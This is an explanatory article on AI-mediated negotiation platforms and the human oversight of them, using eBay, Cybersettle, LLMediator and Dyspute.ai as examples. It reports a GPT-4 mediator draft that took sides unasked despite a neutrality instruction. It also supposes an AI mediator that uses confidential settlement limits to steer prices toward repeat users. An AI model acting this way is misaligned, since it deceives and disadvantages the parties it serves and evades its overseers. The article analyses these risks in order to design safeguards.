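# AI-mediated negotiation and dispute settlement under human oversight

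## What a supervised negotiation platform is

A supervised negotiation platform is an online service on which people in a dispute, or software acting for them, negotiate towards a settlement under fixed rules. An AI system asks the parties questions and suggests terms, while a person watches and can step in. These platforms are part of online dispute resolution (ODR), the wider field of settling disputes through online services, with or without AI. ODR developed largely to handle disputes worth too little to justify the cost of a court or lawyer, such as those over small debts, faulty goods and undelivered parcels.

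### Who decides

Negotiation, mediation and arbitration differ in who decides the outcome. In a negotiation, the parties decide, and there is a settlement only if both agree. Mediation adds a third person but keeps that rule. Under the United Nations convention on mediated settlements, which opened for signature in Singapore in 2019, a mediator is someone "lacking the authority to impose a solution" on the parties. The mediator can ask questions, carry messages and propose terms, but either party can still refuse and leave.

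In arbitration, the third person makes the decision. The parties agree to submit their dispute, and the arbitrator then issues an award, a decision that binds them both. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, which administers arbitrations itself, notes that a party can withdraw on its own from a mediation but not from an arbitration. Parties to an arbitration therefore agree to be bound before anyone knows the result, while parties to a mediation agree once they have seen the terms.

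These procedures are formally separate, but online they are often pages of the same website. In 2016 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, published guidance on ODR that assumes a sequence of stages. Wolters Kluwer's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* sets out the sequence as negotiation through software, then help from a neutral person, then a final stage whose nature the administrator or the neutral should explain. Without that explanation, a user clicking through the stages could easily miss the point at which the power to decide passes to someone else.

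### What each side would accept

In an invented example, a contractor claims $20,000 from a homeowner, who alleges that the work has defects. The contractor would accept as little as $12,000 and the homeowner would pay up to $15,000, but neither knows the other's limit.

Those two limits are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. A reservation value depends on what happens if there is no deal, which negotiation teachers call the BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a term from the handbook *Getting to Yes*. For the contractor and the homeowner the alternative is probably court. Suppose the contractor sees a 70% chance of winning the full $20,000 there, a 30% chance of winning nothing, and $2,000 in costs. Suing is then worth $14,000 less $2,000, and anything under $12,000 is a bad deal. Suppose the homeowner puts the contractor's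 chances at 60% and expects to spend $3,000 on a defence. Losing $12,000 on average and paying $3,000 on top makes $15,000, and any settlement below that is an improvement. (Other beliefs could produce the same limits.)

The range between the limits, here $12,000 to $15,000, is the zone of possible agreement. It exists even though the two disagree about who would win, because that disagreement is worth $2,000 and a trial would cost them $5,000 in total. By settling, they can share the $3,000 difference. If the homeowner's limit were $11,000, the range would be negative, and they would not settle unless one of them changed their limit (Rowe, *More Terms in Negotiation*).

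Limits can change while the parties are still talking. Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, gives the example of a judge ruling against one side on a preliminary motion. He also objects to the common complaint of having "no BATNA", because everyone has some course open after a refusal, however bad. Often that course is to keep refusing while the delay wears the other side down, which a homeowner who is holding the money may find easier than a contractor with wages to pay. Information moves limits even when it is false, which is a problem for a platform. If a message from the software persuades the homeowner that courts nearly always side with contractors, the $15,000 ceiling rises.

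The zone shows that a deal is possible but does not determine the price. At $12,500 the homeowner keeps most of the gain, and at $14,500 the contractor does, though both would do better at either price than at trial. Each side therefore has a reason to hide its limit. A contractor who falsely insists on at least $16,000 might get $14,800, or might end up in court even though both sides would have accepted a deal. A go-between who hears both limits in confidence can see at once that a deal is possible, and can also influence where in the range the price falls.

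### The people and the software

The parties are the people or firms in dispute. Either may use a party's agent, which is software that bargains for one party within limits that party has set. An AI mediator helps both sides reach agreement but, like a human mediator, cannot impose one. The overseer is the human who supervises the negotiations and can step in. A company or public body owns the platform and writes its rules, including who may file a case, how many offers each side gets and what the software reveals to whom.

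An expert group set up by Hong Kong's justice department sorts platforms largely by the operator's main purpose in UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026). Some services exist only to resolve disputes, while others are complaint systems inside a marketplace or a social network. Arbitration and mediation institutions also run platforms, mainly to carry out their ordinary procedures online. The experts worried most about independence in the marketplaces, where the operator typically plays an active part in the dispute.

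eBay's experience bears them out. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, recalls that when he joined eBay to build its system he took the company for a natural mediator, since it was neither the buyer nor the seller. He soon learned otherwise. eBay set the fees, chose which listings to promote and suspended accounts, and users rarely saw it as impartial. Sellers also had a standing advantage over buyers, because they came back again and again and knew the process.

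Public ownership avoids some of these problems but has others. The European Union ran a single platform for consumer disputes from 2016 until March 2025, and the experts attribute its closure to limited uptake and the difficulty of handling consumer cases across borders. A public platform has to persuade the trader to take part, whereas a marketplace already has both parties on it and often holds the payment.

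The experts' draft standard would have platforms, whoever owns them, disclose to users "the balance of control between human decision-makers and automated tools".

### From blind bidding to language models

The first commercial systems handled little besides numbers. *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, a patent application that Burchetta and Brofman filed in August 1998, described the service that became Cybersettle. An insurer entered a claim, and an automatic letter invited the claimant's lawyer to take part. The two sides then typed in demands and offers that neither could see, usually over three rounds. In this method, called blind bidding, the software compares the hidden figures and declares a deal, typically at the midpoint, if they are close enough. The service deleted the figures from failed rounds so that a claimant could name a realistic sum without looking weak.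 Staff helped users and administered the cases, but the software determined the settlements.

eBay began with people. In March 1999 it linked to a pilot scheme run by Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts, and about 200 disputes arrived in two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*, Katsh guesses that those 200 took more human effort than the 60 million a year that eBay's software came to handle.

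eBay's disputes were too small and too numerous for human mediators. The average dispute was about $100, according to Rule, and few people will pay a $30 fee to argue over $50. With 60 million disputes a year, even a staff of 1,000 skilled mediators would have faced 60,000 cases each. So from 2003 eBay built a process with several steps. Software first helped the complainant work out what had gone wrong, then structured a direct negotiation. If that failed, eBay or its payment company PayPal decided the case. Either side could move the dispute to the next step without the other's consent. Rule's team had rejected a process that only helped people talk, partly because a seller who already had the buyer's money could gain by stonewalling.

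The best-known figures in the field come from this system. *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010), a set of slides by eBay's then director of dispute resolution, gives more than 60 million disputes a year, with 90% "resolved entirely by software". Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2024) gives a later figure of over 90% with no human intervention by 2014. These are eBay's numbers about its own product, and they do not mean that 90% of the parties reached an agreement. In ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015), eBay confirmed that algorithms decided certain cases outright. No human was involved in the process for unpaid items until a buyer appealed against a penalty for the second time. Software granted every first appeal automatically, and buyers did not know that it would. The 2010 slides describe only a "majority" of all cases as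 resolved amicably.

Other systems tried to help with disputes about more than one number. The contractor and the homeowner, for example, might trade a lower sum for payment this week, or a higher one for repairs to the defects. Smartsettle, from a Canadian company, takes each side's preferences in confidence and uses optimisation algorithms to suggest outcomes that should satisfy both, according to its developers, Thiessen and Holt (2017). Its products handle disputes ranging from single-issue money claims to complex negotiations, and Vertin notes in *AI in Mediation* that inexperienced parties can have an online human facilitator. Family Winner did something similar for divorcing couples. Each spouse listed the property and valued every item, and the software proposed a division that they could accept or reject. Critics quoted in *Colorado Lawyer* object that such systems do not capture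 justice or fairness. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because the software optimises over the values people enter, and its proposals will reflect any timidity or ignorance behind those values.

All these systems needed their input in a fixed form. eBay even denied angry buyers a text box for their first message and composed it from menu choices. Language models removed that restriction because they can work from whatever the parties write. In *LLMediator*, Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023) built an early prototype on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with three functions. When a party's draft contained abusive words, GPT-4 offered a calmer version, which the party could send, edit or ignore. On request, it drafted a message for a human mediator to revise. It could also reply to the parties without a human mediator's involvement, a function the researchers presented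 as purely experimental. They did not train the model themselves, but used a prompt of a few sentences instructing it to act as a neutral mediator. It wrote messages that requested missing facts, called for respect and suggested compromises.

A year later Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, tested how good such messages were. They wrote 50 dispute scenarios and had language models and human annotators choose a type of intervention for each and write it. In a blind evaluation the models did better than the humans. The test covered writing a sensible message at one point in a written dispute, which is only part of bringing two real people to a settlement. Stronger models have been released since. By July 2026 the lawyers Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed (2026), in *(A)I rest my case*, could treat translation, sorting cases and summarising submissions as largely uncontroversial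 uses of AI, but they wanted much closer scrutiny where it predicts outcomes, scores credibility or generates decisions.

### Why a person supervises

The argument for letting software mediate is mostly about small disputes. Westermann and colleagues report that PARLe-OPC, a Quebec platform run with the province's consumer protection authority, settles 70% of its cases, 45% in direct negotiation and another 25% after mediation begins. Many small disputes elsewhere never reach mediation because mediators are scarce or cost more than the claim is worth. An AI mediator could be available for all of them at any hour.

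In one of the same prototype's test disputes, a camera had broken in the post and the seller asked why he should be liable. The human mediator told GPT-4 to find out the camera's model, value and condition. The draft included those questions, but only after a statement to the seller that the way the item was packed was partly to blame. Nobody had asked for an opinion, and the prompt instructed the model not to take sides. A mediator reviewing the draft could delete that statement, but in the automatic mode it would have gone straight to both parties, and a seller who believed it might well have paid more.

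Human review is weaker protection than it sounds. Westermann and colleagues warn that a mediator may anchor on the suggested message when another approach would have worked better, or come to rely on the model's interpretation of the parties' messages instead of reading them. Colorado Lawyer adds that human mediators have biases too and can handle only a limited number of disputes at once.

Other failures are not apparent from the messages in a case. Suppose an AI mediator learns both limits in the contractor's case and proposes $14,900. Both sides accept, the homeowner because the figure is still below $15,000. The homeowner has no way of knowing that $12,100 would also have closed the deal. One such proposal could be chance, but if the software regularly does this, it favours contractors, who use the platform every month, over homeowners, who use it once. No single homeowner could detect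 the pattern, but an overseer with access to both limits in many cases could. However, an overseer who reads every message in every case costs about as much as a mediator, which the parties to these disputes could not afford in the first place.

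## Dividing control among the parties, the software and the overseer

Human supervision varies between platforms. On one, a mediator rewrites every message before it goes out, while on another, someone gets an alert when a case has been quiet for three days. One way to compare platforms is to ask who holds each of eight powers: admitting a case, setting the agenda, seeing private information, proposing terms, accepting them, pausing or ending the talks, imposing an outcome, and changing the rules.

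Some of these sound administrative but can shape the settlement. If the intake questions in the contractor's case are all about money, nobody may think to propose that the contractor come back and repair the work. Whoever sees both parties' limits can steer the price, as the AI mediator did with its $14,900 proposal. Whoever can change the rules can shift control over everything else without announcing it, for example by setting a new deadline or rewriting a prompt.

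Four common arrangements divide these powers differently. In the first, a human mediator runs the talks and uses AI for drafting and summaries. In the second, an AI mediator runs the talks while a human watches. In the third, used in arbitration, software drafts a decision for a human to sign. In the fourth, software decides the case, and a person reviews it only if a party asks. The table shows who usually holds each power, though platforms often combine two of these arrangements.

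| Power | Human mediator with AI tools | AI mediator watched by a human | AI draft decision signed by a human | Automated outcome with human review on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting a case | Mediator or host institution, if both parties are willing | Mediation provider or owner, if both parties are willing | Arbitration institution, under the parties' agreement | Software, under the owner's filing rules |
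| Setting the agenda | Mediator and parties together | AI mediator, through its questions; parties can add to it | Parties, through their submissions; software sorts these into issues | Owner, through the choices on the form |
| Seeing private information | Mediator, and any AI tool the mediator feeds it to | AI mediator and overseer | Normally nobody, because each side sees the other's submissions | Software; the reviewer, if a party asks |
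| Proposing terms | Parties and mediator; AI may draft | AI mediator and parties | Not needed: software drafts a decision | Not needed: software produces the outcome |
| Accepting terms | Both parties | Both parties | Not needed: the parties agreed in advance to be bound | Not needed: the outcome stands unless a party asks for review |
| Pausing or ending talks | Either party, or the mediator | Either party, or the overseer | Arbitrator; one party cannot withdraw alone | Software, by preset deadlines; the reviewer, once a party asks |
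| Imposing an outcome | Nobody | Nobody | Human arbitrator | Software, then the reviewer |
| Changing the rules | Host institution; the mediator can adapt the process to the case | Owner | Arbitration institution | Owner |

In both forms of mediation, the parties' main protection is their right to refuse. They lose that right under a signed draft or an automated outcome, and depend instead on what information went into the decision and who checks it. In all of these arrangements, they have little say over the rules beyond declining to use the platform.

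### Process control and decision control

Psychologists have studied part of this division since the 1970s. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes how the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker sorted procedures by two kinds of control. Decision control is how far the disputants can dictate the outcome. Process control is "control over the development and selection of information" on which the decision will rest. In the judge-led trials of continental Europe, the court holds both. In an American or English trial, the court decides, but the parties choose most of the evidence. In plain bargaining, the parties hold both kinds of control.

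Mediation fits a little awkwardly because each party has only a veto. The homeowner can refuse to pay $14,500 but cannot make the contractor accept $12,500.

Thibaut and Walker argued that in legal disputes, where one side gains what the other loses, a third party should decide and the disputants should control the evidence. In a 1976 experiment reported in *Procedure*, they worked with LaTour and Houlden to test the preferences of 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg. The students read about an assault claim in which ten statements favoured one side and four the other, with a five-dollar prize for whoever won. They judged 12 procedures, which ranged from bargaining to an official who investigates and decides alone.

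Students in both cities preferred procedures that gave a full opportunity to present evidence, but the two groups disagreed about who should decide. The Chapel Hill students liked the adversary trial best and bargaining least, while those in Hamburg preferred mediation with a representative for each side and liked the investigating judge least. Even in Chapel Hill, the preference for a third party's decision was not statistically significant among disputants who already knew which side the evidence favoured. Answers about "control over the process of evidence presentation" also did not separate cleanly from those about control of the decision, although the theory treats the two as distinct. The researchers attributed this to the wording of the question.

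Those students chose between descriptions on cards, but Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983), in *Decision Control and Process Control Effect on Procedural Fairness Judgements*, put 119 undergraduates through an apparent conflict. They varied how much the students could influence the content of the hearing (process control), whether the decision was binding and whether it favoured the student. Students with more process control judged the procedure fairer whether or not the decision was binding. This is useful for mediation because it suggests that people care how terms are reached even when they can refuse them.

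Litigants do not seem to value decision control as much as mediators do. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* reports a survey of 413 people with new civil cases in California, Oregon and Utah. They preferred procedures in which a third party had control, especially with a lawyer speaking for them, and least liked those in which they would speak freely with the other side. Welsh, in *Disputants' Decision Control in Court-Connected Mediation*, argues from earlier research that people in mediation often feel no control over the outcome. They consistently value a chance to speak, some sign that someone has considered what they said, and even-handed treatment.

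Welsh adds that fair treatment may increase how much control people think they have over the result. That is encouraging for platform designers but also worrying, because a polite and attentive AI mediator could leave the homeowner feeling in charge of a $14,900 settlement that the software had steered.

Giving the parties control of the process can also reduce accuracy. In an early experiment that Sevier describes, people acting as partisan advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while neutral investigators passed on favorable and unfavorable facts in nearly equal proportion. But in another experiment, the outcomes of similar earlier cases swayed decision-makers in the investigator-led procedure and not those in the adversarial one. An AI mediator that asks all the questions seems closer to the neutral investigator. It could plausibly report facts more evenly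 but also be swayed by earlier cases, although these experiments involved only people.

### What each arrangement leaves the parties

With a human mediator, the parties can refuse any terms and can usually add an issue to the agenda by raising it. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 of whom were interested in AI that would support a session without taking it over. One mediator wanted a language model to list the issues and the interests behind each. That would save time, but a grievance missing from the list could go undiscussed unless the mediator noticed the omission. The researchers expect such tools to create work too, since mediators would have to oversee them, defend them to the parties and sometimes push back against them.

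An AI mediator leaves the final decision to the parties but takes over most of the questioning. The features to look for therefore let a party raise something the software did not ask about, correct the software's account of the dispute and make their own offer. These features take little work to add, and according to Lind and colleagues' evidence, they matter even when the proposals are not binding.

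Parties to an arbitration have already given up decision control, so process control is most of the control they have left. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US provider, uses AI to draft decisions in construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* explains that the system summarises each side's submissions and asks, "Did I get it right?" The human arbitrator who issues the award can see the answers. This gives the parties real process control, provided the arbitrator reads their corrections and does not simply sign the draft.

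An automated outcome can leave a party with neither process control nor decision control. eBay's menus, for example, limited buyers' first complaints to terms the company had foreseen. Human review restores some process control, but only after the decision and only for people who request it. Neither LaTour and colleagues nor Lind and colleagues tested whether having a say after the decision works as well as having one before it.

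People do not always want more process control, either. In Sevier's own experiments, participants saw some disputes as mainly about finding the truth and others as mainly about justice. They were more willing to accept a tribunal whose procedure suited the dispute, and an investigator-led procedure suited disputes about the truth. If that carries over to software, people may accept AI-led questioning more readily in a dispute about whether a parcel arrived than in one about how much a homeowner should pay for disappointing work.

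### Dyspute.ai, step by step

Dyspute.ai, a New Hampshire company, sells an AI mediator that works under human oversight. Its founder, the lawyer Renee Jackson, aims it at two-party disputes under $25,000, such as those over a withheld deposit or a missing refund. The first version, released in March 2025, had no human involved. In Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, Jackson recalls that many testers liked it but wanted "a human somewhere involved in the process". The company rebuilt the platform and since January 2026 has sold it mainly to mediation providers, whose mediators can follow the cases and step in.

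A provider opens a case and invites the parties, who each have a private chat with the AI mediator, Adri. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) reports that Adri asks a set of required questions, worded to fit the dispute, and that parties can upload demand letters or briefs. Adri gives no legal analysis. Providers have asked for a score for the strength of a claim, but Jackson has held back, partly because language models tend to rate anyone's case too favorably. Without a score, the software is less likely to shift a party's settlement limit with a bad prediction of what a court would decide.

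Adri turns each party's chat into a summary, which the party can revise before the other side sees it. So each party has some control over how the other first hears its account.

The software then makes its first settlement proposal immediately, before anyone has made an offer. Human mediators tend to propose a settlement only after hours of positioning. Jackson moved this step to the start to avoid the argument over who should go first. The proposal is non-binding, but it is the first number both sides see and they may well bargain around it, so the software has considerable influence over the price even though it can't decide it.

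Each party votes to accept or reject the proposal and can tell Adri why. The other side sees the vote but not the reasons. Mediators who make such proposals typically hide the votes too, for good reason. Suppose Adri proposes $13,500, the contractor accepts and the homeowner rejects. The homeowner now knows that the contractor would take $13,500 and has an incentive to offer less. A contractor who had used the platform before might foresee this and vote no at first, whatever the figure. Visible votes could therefore bring back some of the gamesmanship that Jackson wanted to remove, and first-time users would be worse at it.

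In later rounds the parties can keep voting on Adri's proposals, revise an earlier one or make direct offers. Adri can remove hostile language from an offer before the other party receives it. The process allows up to 15 proposals over seven days. If the parties agree, the platform drafts the settlement, collects signatures and can handle the payment. The base price at launch was $299 per mediation.

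The provider's mediator "can see literally everything", Jackson says, including the intake chats, the votes and the private feedback. Alerts go out when a party votes or has done nothing for three days. She advises someone with hundreds of cases to leave the smooth ones alone and help where the parties have stalled or have questions. But the contractor's case at $14,900 would look smooth, since both sides accept and nobody stalls. Dyspute.ai scores every proposal against quality rubrics that Jackson and her co-founder wrote. This might catch a lopsided price, but only if the rubrics cover where the price falls between the two limits.

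LawNext describes the dashboard as part of the provider workflow, which is separate from the consumer workflow. People who come to the platform on their own may therefore still have no human oversight.

Almost all of this is Jackson's account of her own product, and there is little evidence yet about results. In a class exercise she ran, seven groups of students used a human mediator and seven used an AI mediator on the same facts. She says many preferred the AI. When she spoke to Mediation Magazine, the pilot programmes were only beginning to produce data from real cases.

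### Watching without the power to stop

An overseer who can see everything a system does may still have no power to stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as both monitoring a system and intervening in it. They warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates an illusion of control. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to affect what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A dashboard helps with knowledge of the situation but not with the other three conditions.

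Taking away an overseer's power to act may even weaken their knowledge. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash that followed than participants who had one.

Dyspute.ai's mediators can "step in", but neither LawNext nor Mediation Magazine explains whether they can hold back a proposal, stop the seven-day clock or block a signature. Once the $14,900 proposal has gone out and both sides have accepted, the overseer has no good option. Telling the homeowner what is wrong would reveal the contractor's confidential limit, and cancelling the deal would override a settlement that both parties chose. Before the proposal goes out, the overseer can send it back for another figure. The most useful power is probably to hold outgoing proposals that the software flags,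 since nobody supervising hundreds of cases could check every proposal.

A hold does not fix a fault that recurs across cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone uses data from many cases to retrain or redesign the system. A provider's mediator might notice that Adri's proposals favour contractors and correct them one at a time. But Dyspute.ai decides whether to change Adri, so the provider needs a contract that obliges the company to investigate, or at least lets the provider switch Adri off.

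### Refusing without being able to leave

A party can be free to reject every proposal and still be unable to leave the dispute process. LawNext reports that Dyspute.ai is the default mediator in the dispute clauses of 9to5 Docs' startup contracts. If the mediation fails, the dispute goes to arbitration with another company, New Era ADR. People who sign such a contract agree to both steps before any dispute arises.

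Garcia Ayala and colleagues note that many countries require mediation before a lawsuit. But the value of refusing to settle depends on the next stage. Suppose a contract sent the contractor's case to an arbitration with the same odds as court but costs of $5,000 instead of $2,000. The contractor's limit would fall from $12,000 to $9,000, and the homeowner could hold out for a much lower price. Even if an AI mediator behaved impeccably, it could be helping someone bargain from a position that the contract had weakened.

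Each party should also be able to end the talks early, without a penalty or the other side's consent. This right helps people who want to stall, so the other side needs a way to take the dispute to the next stage alone, as on eBay.

### Who chooses and pays the overseer

Suppose a building firm that brings 200 cases a year pays the platform a subscription. An overseer who keeps holding back proposals that favour the firm could drive away the platform owner's best customer. If the owner also hires and pays the overseer, the overseer may have the power to stop a proposal but not use it. This is why the overseer must also have intentions that fit the role.

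European consumer law limits a trader's control over the people who settle its disputes. *Directive 2013/11/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), as adopted, excludes a procedure if the individual trader alone employs or pays the people in charge. A member state can admit such a procedure only if it meets extra requirements for independence. Under the directive's chapter on *Access to and Requirements Applicable to ADR Entities and ADR Procedures* (ADR is alternative dispute resolution, or settling disputes outside court), the people in charge must have a long enough term of office, nobody may dismiss them without just cause, and neither party may give them instructions. A summary from the European Parliament adds that their pay must not depend on the outcome.

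These rules are sensible for any overseer, but a platform's owner is often not a party to the dispute. A ban on instructions from the parties, as worded, does not stop an owner from telling overseers to raise the settlement rate. Gaube and colleagues say that productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs undermine oversight. In slides that Santa Clara Law published in February 2026, Colin Rule, who built eBay's system, includes "perverse incentives" among the ethical problems for platform designers. He also writes that "it's easy to build an online kangaroo court" and says designers need to address certification and audits of ODR systems.

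Dyspute.ai sells through mediation providers, which gives the overseer some independence from the software company. This helps less if the provider gets most of its cases from one side. A platform could make overseers more independent by assigning them at random, paying them the same whether or not a case settles, and letting them report patterns to someone outside the company.

The owner would still decide what the AI mediator is for. In *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, Sullivan, Shack and Henry ask whether it should focus on reaching a settlement or on the parties' relationship, and how much emotion it should let them express. Software trained on one approach may not vary its answers from case to case as a skilled human mediator might. Garcia Ayala and colleagues add that an AI agent in mediation has to put someone's values first, such as those of the parties, the mediator,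 the host institution or the paying client.

Protecting the overseer's independence therefore means protecting the software's settings as well as the overseer's job. An owner does not need to dismiss an awkward overseer if it can quietly raise the threshold at which the software flags a proposal. The overseer would keep the dashboard and the power to hold proposals back, but would receive fewer proposals to review.

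## Choosing which disputes to accept and obtaining consent

Most platform owners select disputes first by the sum at stake. Dyspute.ai targets disputes under $25,000. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public tribunal that has worked mainly online since 2016, accepts small claims up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025). A ceiling limits the harm a bad settlement can do. It also selects cases in which a lawyer would cost too much anyway, so the parties give up little by trying a cheaper process.

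The number of issues matters because people have to understand a proposal before they can sensibly accept it. A price and a payment date are easy to weigh. If a contractor and a homeowner are also arguing about a neighbour's damaged wall, any deal affects the neighbour, who is not on the platform. *Online Dispute Resolution for Debt and Small Claims Cases* (Shestowsky and Shack, 2022) evaluates a pilot at a court in Collin County, Texas, where the software allowed one participant per side and the clerk excluded cases with several parties on one side.

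HiiL's *The Case of Uitelkaar* (2022) describes an online platform where some Dutch couples work out property, alimony and parenting in a single divorce process. Each couple has a case manager, a lawyer reviews the agreement, and the process takes 25 weeks on average. A platform can accept more complicated disputes if someone pays for more people to work on them.

The evidence should mostly be documents that are easy to upload, such as a contract, photographs of the defects and text messages. If the case depends on what the contractor promised in conversation, somebody may need to hear both people and decide whom to believe. The Civil Resolution Tribunal usually decides cases on written submissions, but a tribunal member can hold a video hearing where necessary.

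The parties must also be able to carry out the terms. Anyone can check whether $13,500 arrived on Friday, but a promise to "fix the kitchen properly" could easily lead to a second dispute. If the settlement includes repairs, it should specify who inspects them and what the homeowner receives if they fail. In British Columbia, a tribunal member can turn agreed terms into an order that the courts will enforce. A private settlement is normally only a contract, and a party may have to sue to enforce it.

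Some disputes need a public decision. The Civil Resolution Tribunal publishes most of its final decisions but not its consent orders, so people with similar disputes can't learn from settlements reached there. If a building firm's standard contract contains an unlawful charge, the firm could settle 200 disputes a year privately and keep the charge in place. A court or regulator should decide whether such a charge is lawful.

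### When to refuse a case or hand it over

Negotiation depends on each side being able to say no, and someone who is afraid of the other party may be unable to refuse. The Civil Resolution Tribunal therefore skips negotiation when a person complains that someone has shared, or threatened to share, an intimate image of them. A case manager with training in gender-based violence helps the applicant prepare the evidence, and a tribunal member decides the case. These cases took 58 days on average in 2024/25, compared with 277 days for all disputes.

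Coercion is hard to detect from messages. The threat may have come by phone, and a frightened party may politely accept the first proposal, so the case looks easy. Before either side sees an offer, a trained person should ask each of them privately whether they feel safe and free to refuse. If the platform then declines the case, it should give the other side a neutral reason, because the real reason could reveal who spoke up. The Dutch divorce tools have been little tested on such cases. *The added value of the Dutch online divorce resolution tools* (2024) notes that they primarily serve lower-conflict cases.

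Incapacity is a reason to refuse a dispute if a party cannot understand the terms or the consequences of accepting them. The Texas court let its clerk or administrator exclude a case after finding that a party was not equipped to use the system. That check works only if someone at the court has dealt with the party. If the problem is instead poor English or a broken phone, an interpreter or a paper form may solve it.

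Urgent risks also need a different route. If the contractor's wiring could start a fire, the homeowner needs an electrician today and perhaps a court order, and waiting through seven days of proposals would be dangerous. Putting a case in a faster queue may not be enough. The Civil Resolution Tribunal gives priority to claims for accident benefits, but in 2024/25 those still took 349 days on average.

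Unequal information is the hardest ground for refusing a dispute to apply, because it is present in almost every consumer dispute. The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah's Chatroom Justice Program* (2022) found that five payday lenders had filed 83% of the small claims in one Utah court over more than two years. A platform that refused every case between a regular user and a beginner would have few cases left. A better test is whether the platform can supply the missing information. In a dispute over home repairs, an independent quote can tell the homeowner what the repairs cost. But if only the contractor knows what is behind the plaster, the homeowner cannot judge any price until an inspector has looked.

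Software can check the amount in dispute and the number of parties. A person should make the other judgements, preferably someone whose pay does not depend on how many cases the platform accepts.

### What consent has to cover

Feinstein (2023), in *Want Your Court Communications to Be Accessible?*, reports that parties without lawyers often do not understand online dispute resolution (ODR) or how to use it, even where a court requires it. In the Texas pilot, only one in ten of the litigants who answered a survey said they had received information about the programme, though the sample was very small.

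The homeowner in the contractor's case should receive a notice explaining that the mediator is software and what it does. The term "AI-assisted" is too vague, because it could describe a spelling checker or a system that chose the $14,900 figure. The notice should also explain whether the software uses private answers, such as the homeowner's $15,000 limit, when it sets a figure.

The word "private" also needs explaining. In an ordinary mediation, a private session is a conversation with one side that the other side does not hear. On a platform, the overseer and staff at the mediation provider and the software company may also read what is said. Before typing anything, the homeowner should be told who can read the messages, how long the company keeps them and whether it trains models on them.

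The notice should also tell the homeowner how to leave the process, where the dispute would go next and whether the deadline for going to court is still running, because an option to leave is of little use without that information. It should say whether the parties can still sue, take legal advice or ask a person to review an automated result. *EU modernises consumer dispute resolution* (Kaztaridou, 2025) explains that new EU rules will require dispute bodies to give advance notice of some automated means.

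One long notice at the start is easy to skip. Resolution Systems Institute's *Toolkit for Making ODR Make Sense to the Public* offers courts a model notice, a video and a self-help guide, which its researchers developed through focus groups and usability tests. A platform could also ask the homeowner a question before the talks begin, such as what happens if both sides keep rejecting proposals. A wrong answer would give the overseer a reason to call. If the case moves to arbitration, the parties should consent again, because they would be giving up their right to refuse.

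### Before the dispute or after it

Consent given after a dispute arises is better informed, because the homeowner knows what the argument is about and can find out how the platform currently works. But it is harder to get both sides to agree. HiiL's *Rechtwijzer*, a post-mortem of an earlier Dutch divorce platform, calls this the "submission problem" and suggests emotions, tactics and distrust as possible causes. A homeowner who is holding the contractor's money also has a financial reason to ignore an invitation to use the platform.

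A clause in the original contract can commit both sides to a platform before they have anything to argue about. In standard terms, this is less fair than in theory, because the firm chooses the platform, perhaps after comparing several, while the customer signs a page that few people read. The consent can also become outdated, since a homeowner who signed the clause three years ago cannot have agreed to whatever an AI model does with private messages today.

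A contract clause agreed before any dispute might reasonably oblige someone to attend mediation, but the platform should still ask for consent to the AI mediator once there is a dispute. The EU's 2013 directive on consumer disputes similarly provides that an agreement made before the dispute does not bind the consumer if it would take away the right to go to court. Firms could also bind only themselves by promising in advance to take part whenever a customer asks.

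### When people are free to stay away

The Dutch government's legal aid board, HiiL and the software company Modria ran Rechtwijzer's divorce service until 2017. After one partner completed an intake form, the platform invited the other, who paid nothing and could give their own views without first having to answer the partner's demands. Close to 60% of those who started a case had a willing partner, reached agreement and had the separation registered. But the service handled only around 700 of the Netherlands' 35,000 divorces a year, according to Legal Futures' *Pioneering ODR platform to rein in ambitions after commercial setback*.

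The people behind Rechtwijzer disagreed about why it struggled. Some thought parties need strong incentives to take part, such as a court's power to decide without them. Others wanted to make the invitation easier and safer to accept. A supporter of England's planned online court argued in a 2017 lecture, quoted in New Law Journal, that people had simply preferred courts. Money also mattered, since the service earned too little from users and its public funding ended. Its successor, Uitelkaar, had served 3,835 clients by March 2022 and still had trouble getting both partners to join. HiiL advises winning over one partner and helping them persuade the other. That may work commercially, but an overseer should then speak to the second partner alone.

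The EU's platform had far more publicity and did worse. Online traders had to link to it but did not have to use it, and it automatically closed a complaint if the trader had not agreed to a procedure within 30 days. The European Commission's *Functioning of the European ODR Platform* (2021) reports that 89% of complaints in 2020 ended this way. The Commission's *Application of Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution for consumer disputes* (2023) reports 20.9 million visits and 177,127 complaints between 2016 and 2022. Only 3,608 complaints went on to a dispute body, and 1,490, less than 1% of all complaints, produced an outcome.

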